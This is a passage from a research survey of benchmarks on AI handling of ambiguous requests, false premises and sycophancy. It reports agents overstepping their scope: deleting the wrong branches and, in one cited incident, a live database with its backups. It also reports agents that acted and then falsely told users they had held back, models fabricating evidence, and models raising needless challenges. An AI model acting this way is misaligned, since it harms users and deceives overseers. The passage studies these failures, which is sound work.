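Many requests are difficult because they lack information, rather than because they can be read in more than one way. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* with VagueBench, a benchmark they made by removing information from complete requests to a commercial assistant. In their example, a user wants an article summarised in five bullet points about its economic implications. One version replaces "summarize" with "work on" and keeps the other details, and a vaguer version says only "Help me work on this article". On average, the first kind of request kept 77% of the original information and the second kept 19%. The 250 complete requests in the test set serve as controls.

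GPT-5.4 asked clarifying questions about 1.6% of the first kind of request and 10.8% of the second. The rates were 8.8% and 8.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 2.4% and 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 asked more often when more information was missing, while Claude's rate stayed about the same. These models date from 2026, and the strongest models at the end of that year may behave differently.

Two graduate students judged that at least 96% of a sample of the vague requests warranted a question. But they saw each vague request beside the complete one, so they knew what was missing. A reader who saw only the vague requests might answer some of them without asking. If someone asks for five bullet points on the economic implications of an article, a summary is the obvious response, and correcting a wrong guess would take one message. Another user wrote "Palo Alto Japanese food" but wanted a restaurant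 with a private room for a business dinner at around $120 a head. A list with prices and seating might serve that user as well as a series of questions.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues tested the effect of prompting on Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. Without the prompt, it had asked questions in response to about 2% or fewer of the requests of each kind. When told to ask if it needed information, it did so for about 38% of the first kind of vague request, whose aim was unclear, and 47% of the second, but also for about 43% of the complete requests, which served as controls. The paper takes this as evidence that the model already had the ability to ask and that its training had suppressed it. The result does show that the model could produce questions, but it asked about complete requests more often than about those with an unclear aim, so the prompt made it more likely to ask without making it much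 better at recognizing when a question was needed.

### Conversations of several turns

After asking one question, an assistant has to decide whether to ask another. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,020 ambiguous requests, such as "Help me write a report". It extended each into six short conversations, in which a simulated user either gave a precise, vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong reply, or refused to clarify. At each turn the model had to choose between asking and answering. The right choice was to answer if the user had replied precisely or refused to clarify, and to ask again otherwise. The table shows how often four of the ten models chose correctly.

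| Model | First request (should ask) | After a vague reply (should ask) | After a precise reply (should answer) | After a refusal (should answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.7% | 81.9% | 69.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 95.5% | 48.7% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.1% | 94.8% | 36.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.4% | 36.5% | 96.6% | 72.9% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early. This was true of Qwen2.5 7B, which mostly answered after any reply, however vague. Gemini and Claude had the opposite fault. Gemini asked another question of more than 85% of the users who had declined to say more, and Claude did the same with 63% of those who had just given a precise reply. Claude's extra questions are easier to defend than Gemini's, because a precise reply can still leave out a necessary detail, such as how long a report should be. Luo and colleagues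 didn't record which details each request needed, so it's unclear how many of Claude's extra questions were reasonable.

Luo and colleagues also report that accuracy falls sharply as conversations get longer. For GPT-4.1, it fell from 77.7% on the first turn to 56.9% on the second. Most of this drop is probably due to the scoring method, which seems to count a second turn as correct only if the first was correct too. Such a score would fall even if the model chose equally well on every turn. Averaged over the six kinds of reply, GPT-4.1 made the right choice on the second turn 72.1% of the time, and 0.777 × 0.721 is about 0.56, close to the reported score. For Qwen2.5 7B, 0.874 × 0.579 gives 0.506, exactly the second-turn figure in the paper. The conversations also ended after two or three turns, so they provide little evidence about long ones.

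### Scoring the whole conversation

Counting right and wrong choices treats a needless question and a wrong guess as equally bad. Ta and colleagues built RegretBench to weigh them against each other. Each test begins with an ambiguous request and a hidden intention. The model can ask up to five questions before answering, and a simulated user replies. The reward for a conversation is

*R* = *U* − *C* − *P*.

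*U* is 1 if the model settles on the intention the user had and 0 otherwise. *C* is a cost that grows with the amount of text the model produces, and *P* adds up penalties for such things as questions that don't help to distinguish the possible intentions, or questions asked after the matter is settled. Regret is the reward the model missed compared with a reference planner, a program that chooses questions using the benchmark's own list of possible intentions:

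*Regret* = *R*(planner) − *R*(model).

GPT-4.1 found the right intention in 79.3% of conversations on factual questions. Its average cost was 0.113 and its average penalty 0.021, so its reward was 0.793 − 0.113 − 0.021, or about 0.66. Its regret was 0.337, so the planner earned almost 1. To judge the size of this loss, Ta and colleagues divide regret by the amount the planner gains over answering at once. A score of 0 means that a model does as well as the planner, and a score of 1 means that it does no better than answering at once. GPT-4.1 scored 0.58, so it captured 42% of the benefit that asking could bring.

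Some models compare differently on reward than on accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right intention in 84% of conversations, more often than GPT-4.1, but it wrote more and incurred higher penalties, so the two earned the same reward. Llama 4 Scout was right as often as GPT-4.1 but needed an average of 2.1 turns of questions, compared with 1.2 for GPT-4.1, and its reward was only 0.44.

But the cost term is a poor measure of the burden on the user. K2-Think V2, a reasoning model, was right 74% of the time but had a reward of −4.24. It took about twice as many turns as Llama 4 Scout, yet its cost term was 21 times as high, so most of that must have come from the amount of text it generated rather than the number of questions. If much of that text was reasoning a user would never read, the score greatly exaggerates how tiresome the model would be to talk to.

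RegretBench is a fairer test of how well models clarify requests than of how often they should. It penalises needless questions within a conversation but includes no clear requests, so it can't show whether a model would answer those without asking a question. It also treats every possible intention as equally likely, so *p*, as used in the calculation for the desktop example, is at most 50%. This makes asking look better than it would for requests with one dominant reading.

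### Detecting, deciding and choosing

An assistant that proceeds on the wrong reading may have missed the ambiguity, decided not to ask, or asked about the wrong thing. *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (2026) proposes separate scores for noticing the problem and for the quality of the questions. No single test here measures all three causes well, but several used the same model, which helps to tell the causes apart.

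GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on about 0.3% of ambiguous questions when Su and Cardie told it to answer. In ClarifyMT-Bench, where it had to choose between asking and answering, it asked for clarification on about 78% of the opening requests, and in RegretBench it averaged more than one turn of questions per conversation. The requests were different, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The decision to ask depends heavily on whether the instructions present it as an option. Ordinary chat usually doesn't present that option, and developers often tell their assistants to try answering first. This is the clearest reason the rates of asking are so low, and it explains why a model can call a question ambiguous in one setting and answer it without comment in another.

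Changing the decision alone would not solve the problem, because the models are also poor at telling which requests need a question. The prompted Qwen model asked about complete and vague requests at similar rates, and the models that Su and Cardie tested flagged many clear questions. After Zhang, Bao and colleagues trained the Qwen model to ask, it asked about roughly 90% of vague requests and only 5% of complete ones, so the requests contain enough clues for a model to learn the difference. But the researchers had made the training and test requests vague in the same way, and the skill transferred only partly to AmbigQA, where the trained model asked about 16% of the ambiguous questions.

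Models choose better questions when the missing information is concrete. Luo and colleagues judged the questions that models wrote for ClarifyMT-Bench and found them better when a specific fact was missing than when the user's aim was unclear. VagueBench found a similar pattern. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked about requests with most of their details removed, it recovered an average of 0.56 missing items per turn, compared with 0.08 when only the aim was unclear, although the second figure rests on about 22 requests. There was less to recover when only the aim was unclear, but the simulated user would have stated the aim if Claude had asked about it. In the desktop example, the equivalent mistake would be asking which folders to use without asking whether the user wants anything deleted.

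## Tests with false premises

When a request is ambiguous, the assistant may have to ask the user, because only the user knows which reading is right. When a question contains a false premise, the assistant may understand what the user means but must check a claim the user takes for granted, and the user is often the wrong person to ask. For example, someone who asks how to restore files from last night's backup believes that there was a backup, and would say so if asked. Asking would have almost no expected information gain, because the user would give the same reply whether or not the backup existed. The assistant has to look for the backup or rely on what it already knows.

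Suppose a user writes that their 70-year-old mother has advanced lymphoma and that her friends say nobody will treat it at this stage. The user asks what the family should expect. The question is clear, but its premise is false, because doctors can treat advanced lymphoma and sometimes cure it. The assistant could respond in four ways.

| What the assistant does | Example | What the family may then believe |
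|---|---|---|
| Accommodates the premise | Describes palliative care and how the symptoms will progress | Nothing can be done, and the assistant agrees |
| Corrects it | "Advanced lymphoma can be treated, so ask her oncologist about the options" | Treatment may be possible |
| Asks about it | "Has her oncologist said that she won't be treated?" | The companions may be wrong |
| Refuses to answer | "I can't give medical advice" | Whatever they believed before |

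Accommodating the premise does the most harm, because it would seem to give the family a second opinion in favour of giving up on treatment. Refusing adds nothing false but leaves the mistake uncorrected. Asking is more useful here than in the backup example, because the family knows whether a doctor was involved, and a doctor might have judged this patient too frail for treatment. A good reply would therefore correct the general claim and ask about this patient.

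### Patient questions built on cancer myths

The lymphoma question is one of 585 in *Cancer-Myth*, a benchmark by Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025). They first had three cancer physicians rate answers to 25 real patient questions. The physicians gave GPT-4 Turbo's answers an average of 4.13 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for those of medical social workers, but noticed that the models often left patients' misconceptions uncorrected.

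Zhu and colleagues collected 994 myths about cancer treatment and had a model write patient questions that assumed each myth was true. A model then answered each question, and GPT-4o scored the answer. An answer got 1 if it corrected or questioned the premise, 0 if it showed some awareness of the problem without fully addressing it, and −1 if it missed the problem. Only questions whose answers scored −1 became candidates. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote and answered questions about all the myths, which produced nearly all of the 1,692 candidates. Physicians reviewed 888 of these and kept the 585 in which the premise was false and the proposed correction was medically sound.

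In the first version of the paper, no model fully corrected more than 30% of the premises. The latest version includes newer models, and the best of them, GPT-5, corrected 42.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 41.4%, Claude 4 Sonnet 40.0% and GPT-4o only 5.8%.

These percentages don't show how often the models miss false premises in ordinary use, because Zhu and colleagues kept only questions that a model had already failed. GPT-4o had failed just over half of the candidate questions, so its very low score is largely a result of the selection. The newer models' scores are fairer because those models weren't used to select the questions, but they were still tested on a set chosen for its difficulty. Some of the premises are also debatable. In one question, a family planning regular skin checks for a brother with melanoma asks how often he should have them. Under the benchmark, the reply should point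 out that melanoma can also develop in the eyes or inside the body. That is useful to know, but a model that gave only the recommended frequency would hardly be accepting a myth.

GPT-5 did much better on real patients' questions. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on Misconceptions in Multi-Turn Medical Conversations*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected 2,437 conversations between patients and physicians from AskDocs, an online forum. GPT-5 and a Claude Haiku model corrected about 85% of the misconceptions in patients' opening questions, but the rate fell to roughly 50% within two follow-up questions.

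Munnangi and Savage then replaced the models' earlier replies with physicians' replies and found that much of the decline came from the models' own mistakes carrying over. This is better evidence than the WildChat logs that failures compound, because the patients' questions stayed the same and only the earlier replies changed. Once an assistant has accepted a premise, its later replies can build on it. The models still made mistakes after the physicians' replies, so carried-over mistakes don't explain the whole decline.

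### Knowing that a premise is false and saying so

An assistant may accommodate a false premise because it doesn't know the premise is false, or because it knows but doesn't use that knowledge. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) separated these two cases with questions about German politics. Before the 2024 European elections, German parties had stated their positions on 38 claims for an official voting advice tool, which provided a record of what each party supported.

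They asked about each position directly, in a positive and a negative form, such as whether it was true that the AfD, a far-right party, favoured permanent border controls within the EU, and whether it was true that the party did not. They also asked loaded questions, such as whether voters resented the AfD's opposition to these controls. The AfD actually supports the controls, but Llama 3 replied that many voters seemed angry about the party's opposition, which accommodates the false premise. The table gives percentages of replies, as judged by human annotators.

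| Model | Accommodated the false premise | Gave an imprecise answer | Rejected the premise | Answered direct questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.3 | 48.1 | 20.7 | 51.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.1 | 25.5 | 10.4 | 61.6 |

Guessing would get half of the direct questions right, so Llama seems to have known little about the parties. GPT-4o knew much more. The researchers asked each direct question three times in each of its two forms. They credited a model with firm knowledge only if it got all six answers right, because a model that always said yes would get three. Where GPT-4o had firm knowledge, it rejected the false premise in all three replies to 53% of the loaded questions. For the other 47%, it accommodated the premise or gave an imprecise answer at least once.

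Knowledge still made a large difference. Of the loaded questions where GPT-4o had got at most one direct answer right, it accommodated the premise every time in 85%. But rejecting a premise doesn't always reflect knowledge. GPT-4o consistently rejected a quarter of the false premises about the AfD even where its direct answers were close to guesses, perhaps because controversial parties attract more fact-checking. The three models date from 2024, and the study was in German, so the rates may not apply to current assistants.

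*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) reports a newer test in medicine, in which nine models made a diagnosis and then talked with patient personas who held beliefs of different strengths. All nine, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, became less accurate on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Most of the changes in diagnosis came at the patient's first objection. Of the changes Claude Sonnet 5 made over three patient turns, 70.5% came in response to the first. Since accuracy fell, the models must have abandoned some correct diagnoses, so lack of knowledge can't explain the loss. These patients disagreed openly, so the models only had to hold to their conclusion and didn't have to detect a hidden premise.

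The form of a request also affects how often models challenge false claims. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) put each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five requests. The mildest was a neutral question, and the strongest was a demand for an article with citations supporting the claim. Averaged over all five requests, the share of false claims that models with reasoning turned on failed to challenge was between 26% and 42%. It rose to between 37% and 70% when the user demanded an article.

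Some users who ask for such an article know that the claim is false and want the article for a debate or a piece of fiction, so writing it isn't always a mistake. Inventing the evidence is harder to defend. The researchers read 240 replies in which two of the models had supported a false claim, and found that about 12% relied on fabricated evidence, nearly all in response to requests for an article or report. In 43% of the 240 replies, the reasoning showed the model selecting favourable information, leaving out contrary evidence or misrepresenting facts. In 57%, the model expressed doubt in its reasoning. The models could have included those doubts in their replies, which would have warned users who believed the claim while still giving the others the article they wanted.

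Reasoning made models somewhat better at rejecting false claims, but sometimes worse at accepting true ones. When Qwen 3 8B reasoned first, its accuracy rose from 55% to 67% on false claims but fell from 77% to 70% on true ones. Part of its gain may therefore have come from a greater tendency to disagree, which would also lead to needless challenges. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both, mostly on the true claims.

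### Accepting the user's framing in personal advice

In personal advice, the premise is often a way of seeing the situation rather than a fact that anyone can look up. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the ELEPHANT paper, gives the example of someone who asks how to become more fearless after having bad falls and nearly being hit by a car while longboarding. GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence. A person replied that the fear sounded normal and healthy, and that the user should treat it as a friend.

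The final version of *ELEPHANT* tested 11 models on 3,027 requests for advice. The models accepted the user's framing in 88% of their replies, compared with 60% for people answering the same requests. Accepting someone's framing is often reasonable, so the human rate is a useful baseline. The models also failed to challenge 86% of 3,777 statements containing an assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". This test had no human replies for comparison, and nobody could tell from one sentence whether the partner cared. A reply could still have asked what had happened, as GPT-5 did when a user called his girlfriend a psycho.

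Newer models still accept many framings, and how often they do can depend on how people access them. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault. They sent each post through the company's chat website and through its API, which developers use to send requests from their own programs.

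| Model | Accepted the framing through the API | Accepted the framing on the website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 62.8% | 92.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.9% | 59.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 63.1% |

Companies add their own instructions and other features to their websites, which may explain the large difference for ChatGPT, but the experiment can't show which feature was responsible. Researchers usually test models through the API, which most people don't use, so other tests may not reflect what most people see. For ChatGPT, an API test would have underestimated the rate of accepted framing by about 30 percentage points.

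The percentages are probably too high. GPT-4o judged whether each reply accepted the framing, and when two people judged 100 of the replies, they found acceptance in 31% and 36%, compared with GPT-4o's 53%. The two people agreed with each other on 83 of the 100. The same judge agreed much better with human raters in ELEPHANT, so it may be less reliable on replies from newer models. If it overcounts to the same degree everywhere, the gap between ChatGPT's website and its API is real even though both figures are too high. But the judge might also react to differences in style between the two, such as a warmer opening sentence.

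### Needless challenges

An assistant that disputed every premise would catch all the false ones but be useless, so Zhu and colleagues also measured false alarms. They assembled 150 questions that models had flagged as containing a false premise but that physicians found to contain none. They then used an automatic method to rewrite the models' instructions so that the models would watch for false premises. With the new instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 88% of the Cancer-Myth premises, up from 41%, but it also found a false premise in 32% of the sound questions, up from 4%. Its score on MedQA fell from 92% to 85%. (Their abstract gives 80% for corrections and 41% for false alarms, a pair that doesn't match any single model in their results.) A team of GPT-4o agents with an added monitoring agent disputed 65% of the sound questions.

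Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how common false premises are. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, read 100 WildChat questions and found a false premise in about 13% of them. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be between 8% and 21%.

Suppose 100 patients write to Gemini, and 13 of their messages contain a false premise. At the rates Zhu and colleagues report, the original instructions would lead to about 5 justified corrections and 3 or 4 needless ones. The new instructions would lead to about 11 justified corrections and 28 needless ones, so more than two thirds of the corrections would be mistaken. The change adds about 6 justified corrections and 24 needless ones, so it is worth making only if missing a false premise does more than four times as much harm as a needless correction. That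 is easy to believe when a patient might forgo treatment, but not when someone has the wrong year for a film. The calculation probably overstates the number of needless corrections, because the 150 sound questions had already misled a model, and ordinary questions should cause fewer.

Wang and colleagues compared a range of methods for catching false premises on four sets of questions, including Cancer-Myth. A model scored each reply from 1 to 5. For a question with a false premise, a high score meant that the reply had identified it, and for a sound question, a high score meant that the reply hadn't tried to correct anything. They combined the two averages as

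*V* = 0.13 *F* + 0.87 *T*,

where *F* is the average for questions with a false premise and *T* is the average for sound ones. Methods that did better on *F* generally did worse on *T*, and simply answering the question had the best combined score. The weights make this likely. Raising *F* by two whole points adds 0.26, while lowering *T* by half a point takes away 0.44. The formula counts a point lost on either kind of question as equally bad, so it can't settle what an assistant should do when a missed premise is dangerous.

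The trade-off arises largely because models are poor at checking premises, even those already picked out for them. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash premises from the cancer questions and asked whether each was true. It rejected 93% of the false premises but accepted only 33% of the true ones, or 22% with reasoning turned on. On simpler factual questions, it accepted 74% of the true premises, or 76% with web search. Because models reject so many true claims, rejecting a false one is weak evidence of knowledge unless the model also accepts the corresponding true claim, as Lachenmaier and colleagues required.

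Assistants can also annoy users by disputing a premise that the conversation has already settled. In the essay *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models*, Larson distinguishes asking whether a claim is true from assuming it and asking what follows. If a physician says that a biopsy confirmed a skin cancer, a colleague will discuss treatment and won't normally ask whether there was a biopsy. Larson complains that language models keep returning to the evidence for such premises, and blames training that rewards caution.

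The complaint describes a real kind of misunderstanding. If a novelist asks how Europe would have developed had Rome never fallen, replying that Rome did fall treats an assumption as a mistake. But we don't know how often assistants do this, because Larson gives no counts and the measurements of needless challenges cover true premises that the user believed. Researchers could find out by presenting the same false claim once as the user's belief and once as an explicit assumption. Correcting it both times would be overcautious, while never correcting it would be accommodating.

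## Tests of agents that act on unclear instructions

When a chat assistant misreads a request or accepts a false premise, it usually gives a bad answer, which the user can still decide not to act on. An agent is an assistant that carries out a task itself, for example by editing files or running commands, and uses the result of each step to choose the next. If it misreads the request, it may take dozens of steps based on the mistake before anyone sees the result. An agent that wrongly decided to sort a desktop by date might also rename the files, update the shortcuts and remove the folders it had emptied. The user would have to undo all of these changes, and some steps, such as permanently deleting files, cannot be undone.

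Users may also not be watching what the agent does. According to Anthropic's figures, as summarised by the investment professionals' association CFA UK, new users of its coding agent Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites another Anthropic figure, that users approve 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most of the approved actions may have been fine, but the figure fits OpenAI's concern that users might get used to approving everything.

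Ji and colleagues also describe a 2026 incident at a company called PocketOS. An agent was reportedly working on a task in the company's test environment, but the instruction didn't confine it to that environment. It deleted the live database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

### Guessing which object the user meant

To measure this kind of mistake, Ji and colleagues built UnderspecBench from 69 routine tasks in running software, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, 2,208 in all. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the object, and whether they describe a contained setting or a shared, live one. The most explicit versions name a single object, while the vaguest say something like "the old one" when several objects fit. The files,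 the tools and the correct action are the same in every version of a task.

After each run, a program compares the system with its earlier state. Suppose the user wants one branch deleted. If the agent deletes only that branch, the run is a safe success. If it deletes a colleague's branch, it has hit the wrong target. If it deletes the right branch with a command that also removes others, it has exceeded the scope of the request. Ji and colleagues count either mistake as overstepping, and many runs contained both. The table gives percentages of all runs. Most of the runs it leaves out ended in a refusal, or in a plan or report without any action.

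| Agent program and model | Safe success | Overstepped | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 |
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 |

The abstract says that agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but those percentages cover only the runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The difference matters most for DeepSeek-v4, which overstepped in about 56% of the runs in which it acted, at the low end of the range. Because it acted in 83% of runs, it overstepped more often overall than any other model.

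Vague references to the object caused most of the decline in safe successes. When the instruction identified the object uniquely, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were safe successes, compared with 8.6% when the reference was vaguest. The benchmark's design explains part of this decline, because it accepts only one object and a guess among several candidates will usually be wrong. A question is also most useful in these cases, since the agent can list the candidates and the user can pick one. Agents did ask more often as the object became less clear.

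The agents paid little attention to the stakes, even though asking is more useful when a mistake would do more harm. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained setting and 64.0% when it described a shared or live one. Claude Code asked slightly more often in the second case, 47.1% of the time compared with 42.0%. Only the wording changed, so an agent that inspected the system would have found the same files either way. The result shows that agents barely react to being told that the stakes are high, but it doesn't show whether they would ignore danger they could see.

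Asking more questions didn't always reduce mistakes. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex program as in OpenCode, and Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a dedicated tool for it. But the model overstepped equally often in both programs. In Codex, it had fewer safe successes and fewer runs that ended in a plan, so it seems to have asked many of the extra questions in runs where it would otherwise have done the job correctly or done nothing. The programs also differ in other ways, so the tool may not explain the whole contrast.

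Ji and colleagues don't mention telling the agents to ask clarifying questions, so these rates reflect the agents' default behaviour when nobody has to approve their actions. The models are small or outdated, and stronger ones may ask at different rates.

### Acting in one case and holding back in the other

An agent could avoid every mistake in UnderspecBench by never acting. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rules out that strategy by testing agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other task differs in one detail, such as a missing date or a tool that fails, and the agent should ask or refuse. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses would therefore score 0%, and one that chooses at random whether to act could score at most 25%.

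The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5% of the cases that called for action but held back in only 65.4% of those that didn't. Claude acted correctly less often (76.5%) but held back correctly more often (79.0%). On average, the 17 models acted correctly in 80.6% of the cases that called for action and held back in 59.1% of those that didn't.

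Two of the eight categories concern unclear requests. The models got about 51% of pairs right on average when a necessary detail was missing, and about 39% when the instruction fitted more than one action. The benchmark gives the same credit for asking as for refusing, so these scores don't show how often the models asked.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also found that some agents acted first and then told the user that they had held back. This happened in only 2.6% of the cases that called for restraint, but GPT-5.1 did it in about 10% of such cases in which it was able to change something. This creates false common ground in a particularly harmful way, because the user believes that nothing has happened and has no reason to check. In a related failure, seven models pointed out that the instructions for rebooking a flight contradicted each other only after they had cancelled it, when asking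 a question could no longer save the booking.

As in UnderspecBench, the possibility of doing damage made little difference. Agents held back correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved changing something and 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information.

### Building software from an incomplete request

Some tests tell the agent to ask questions, so they measure how well it uses them but not whether it would ask unprompted. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts 100 software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and some project files, with instructions to clarify whatever is missing. A second model plays the client, and a third checks the client's replies for accuracy. The agent decides when to stop asking, and after that it can't contact the client again.

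Li, Wang and colleagues then continue from the same conversation in two separate runs. In one, the agent writes the software, and the job counts as done only if the software passes every acceptance test. In the other, the agent answers questions about what the client wants and gets half credit for incomplete answers. Separating the runs keeps the agent from getting hints from those questions while it writes the software. The table shows six of the nine models.

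| Model | Implementation score (jobs that passed every test) | Clarification score (answers about requirements) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

With only 100 jobs, the differences among the top models are within the margin of error. GPT-6 Astra may also have had an advantage because it helped identify the requirements and write the tests.

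To find out how much the questions helped, Li, Wang and colleagues gave two of the weaker models different access to the client's requirements.

| What the agent could learn from the client | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 5% |
| Answers to questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Answers to questions before and during coding | 26% | 13% |
| All the requirements at the start | 75% | 71% |

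Asking before coding raised the share of completed jobs by 43 percentage points for Luna and 34 for GLM-5.3 Flash. These gains are large partly because one missing requirement fails the whole job. Luna's success rate on individual requirements rose from 37.5% to 82.7%. Another reason is that some of the missing details were agreements about how to start the program or format its output, which the models could not have worked out through good judgement. The gains for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are unknown because neither did the jobs without a client.

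The agents tended to stop asking questions early. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. Agents could work out some of the rest from the project files, but Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash did much better when given the full list, so they had left useful questions unasked.

Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, 2.8% to 6.4% of the agents' answers about it were wrong. The client would have good reason to think the agent had understood. On Clark and Schaefer's account, a paraphrase would expose the mistake, and the results suggest that it is worth asking for one before the agent starts work. When an agent's answer about a requirement was correct, its software met that requirement 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 34% to 68% when the answer was wrong. But the check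 would miss some failures. Luna correctly explained that a program should report an error when it received malformed data, then wrote code that turned one kind of malformed data into a valid empty list.

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICAE-Bench*, ran a similar test with 480 projects based on real open-source software. The agents were again told to ask first, but they could ask only 16 questions of a simulated client, who answered precise questions and rejected vague ones. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of the individual test cases, and no model completed more than 13 whole projects. These scores are far below those in SWE-Clar, but the models were older than those in SWE-Clar, the projects were often very large, and the client was less helpful, so the gap doesn't measure how much models have improved.

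ICAE-Bench shows more about what happens after the agent gets its answers. GPT-5.5 recovered more of the hidden requirements than Claude Opus 4.8 but passed slightly fewer tests. In a smaller set of 50 projects, raising the limit from 8 questions to 16 increased GLM-5.1's pass rate from 22.9% to 37.4%. With a limit of 24, the agent uncovered more requirements, but its pass rate fell to 34.4%. When Peng and colleagues instead kept the limit at 16 and supplied example tests as runnable files, the rate rose to 61.8%, although the agent could have obtained the same examples by asking. Running the files lets the agent check its understanding against its own code, which it can't do with an answer given in conversation.

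The kind of ambiguity matters too. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) made short programming problems unclear by leaving out the goal, leaving out a technical condition, or replacing a precise term with a vague one such as "clean up" or "organize". Without clarification, GPT-4o solved 9.8% of the problems with a missing goal, 10.4% of those with a missing condition and 6.7% of those with a vague term. These differences amount to only a few problems, but vague terms were also the hardest for most of the other models, and AgentAbstain's results for ambiguous actions show a similar pattern. A plausible reason is that an instruction with a vague word looks complete, which makes the ambiguity harder to notice than a missing detail.

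### When in a task a question helps

An agent can also ask the right question too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* expresses the cost of delay as an upper limit on what an answer can be worth. In slightly simplified notation,

*V*(*t*) ≤ *V*(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*)).

Here *V*(0) is the value of the missing information at the start, *V*(*t*) is its value at time *t*, and *C*(*t*) is the share of the work that the agent has done based on a guess by time *t* and can't undo. In the desktop example with permanent deletion, the question was worth 2 at the start. If the agent has erased 10 of the 40 files, *C* is 0.25 and the question is worth at most 1.5.

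To measure the effect, the researchers removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it after the agent had completed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of steps. The agents couldn't ask for the information, so the results measure its value separately from their skill at asking. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts, for two kinds of missing information. MCP-Atlas tasks are short and use online tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tasks are repairs to existing code.

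| When the agent got the information | MCP-Atlas: goal | MCP-Atlas: input | SWE-Bench Pro: goal | SWE-Bench Pro: input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80 | 57 | 83 | 83 |
| After 10% of the steps | 78 | 46 | 86 | 100 |
| After 30% | 50 | 36 | 81 | 92 |
| After 50% | 44 | 36 | 67 | 79 |
| After 70% | 39 | 32 | 81 | 79 |
| After 90% | 39 | 25 | 71 | 75 |
| Never | 40 | 33 | 46 | 63 |

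On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early was almost as good as having it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through. Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, helped less and lost its value more gradually. According to the abstract, clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but the table doesn't support such a general claim. On SWE-Bench Pro, even very late information was much better than none, probably because an agent can rewrite code and so fix more of its earlier work. Each figure is based on only about 20 to 30 combinations of model and task, which probably explains some of the uneven changes from row to row.

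SWE-Clar provides another reason to ask early. Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash completed far fewer jobs when they could keep asking questions during coding than when they had to finish asking before they started. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up old assumptions with new answers. Agents that could ask later may also have started coding with less information. Both explanations are reasons to settle the main requirements before coding starts, but neither is a reason for an agent to keep quiet about a problem it discovers halfway through.

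### How often agents ask when nobody tells them to

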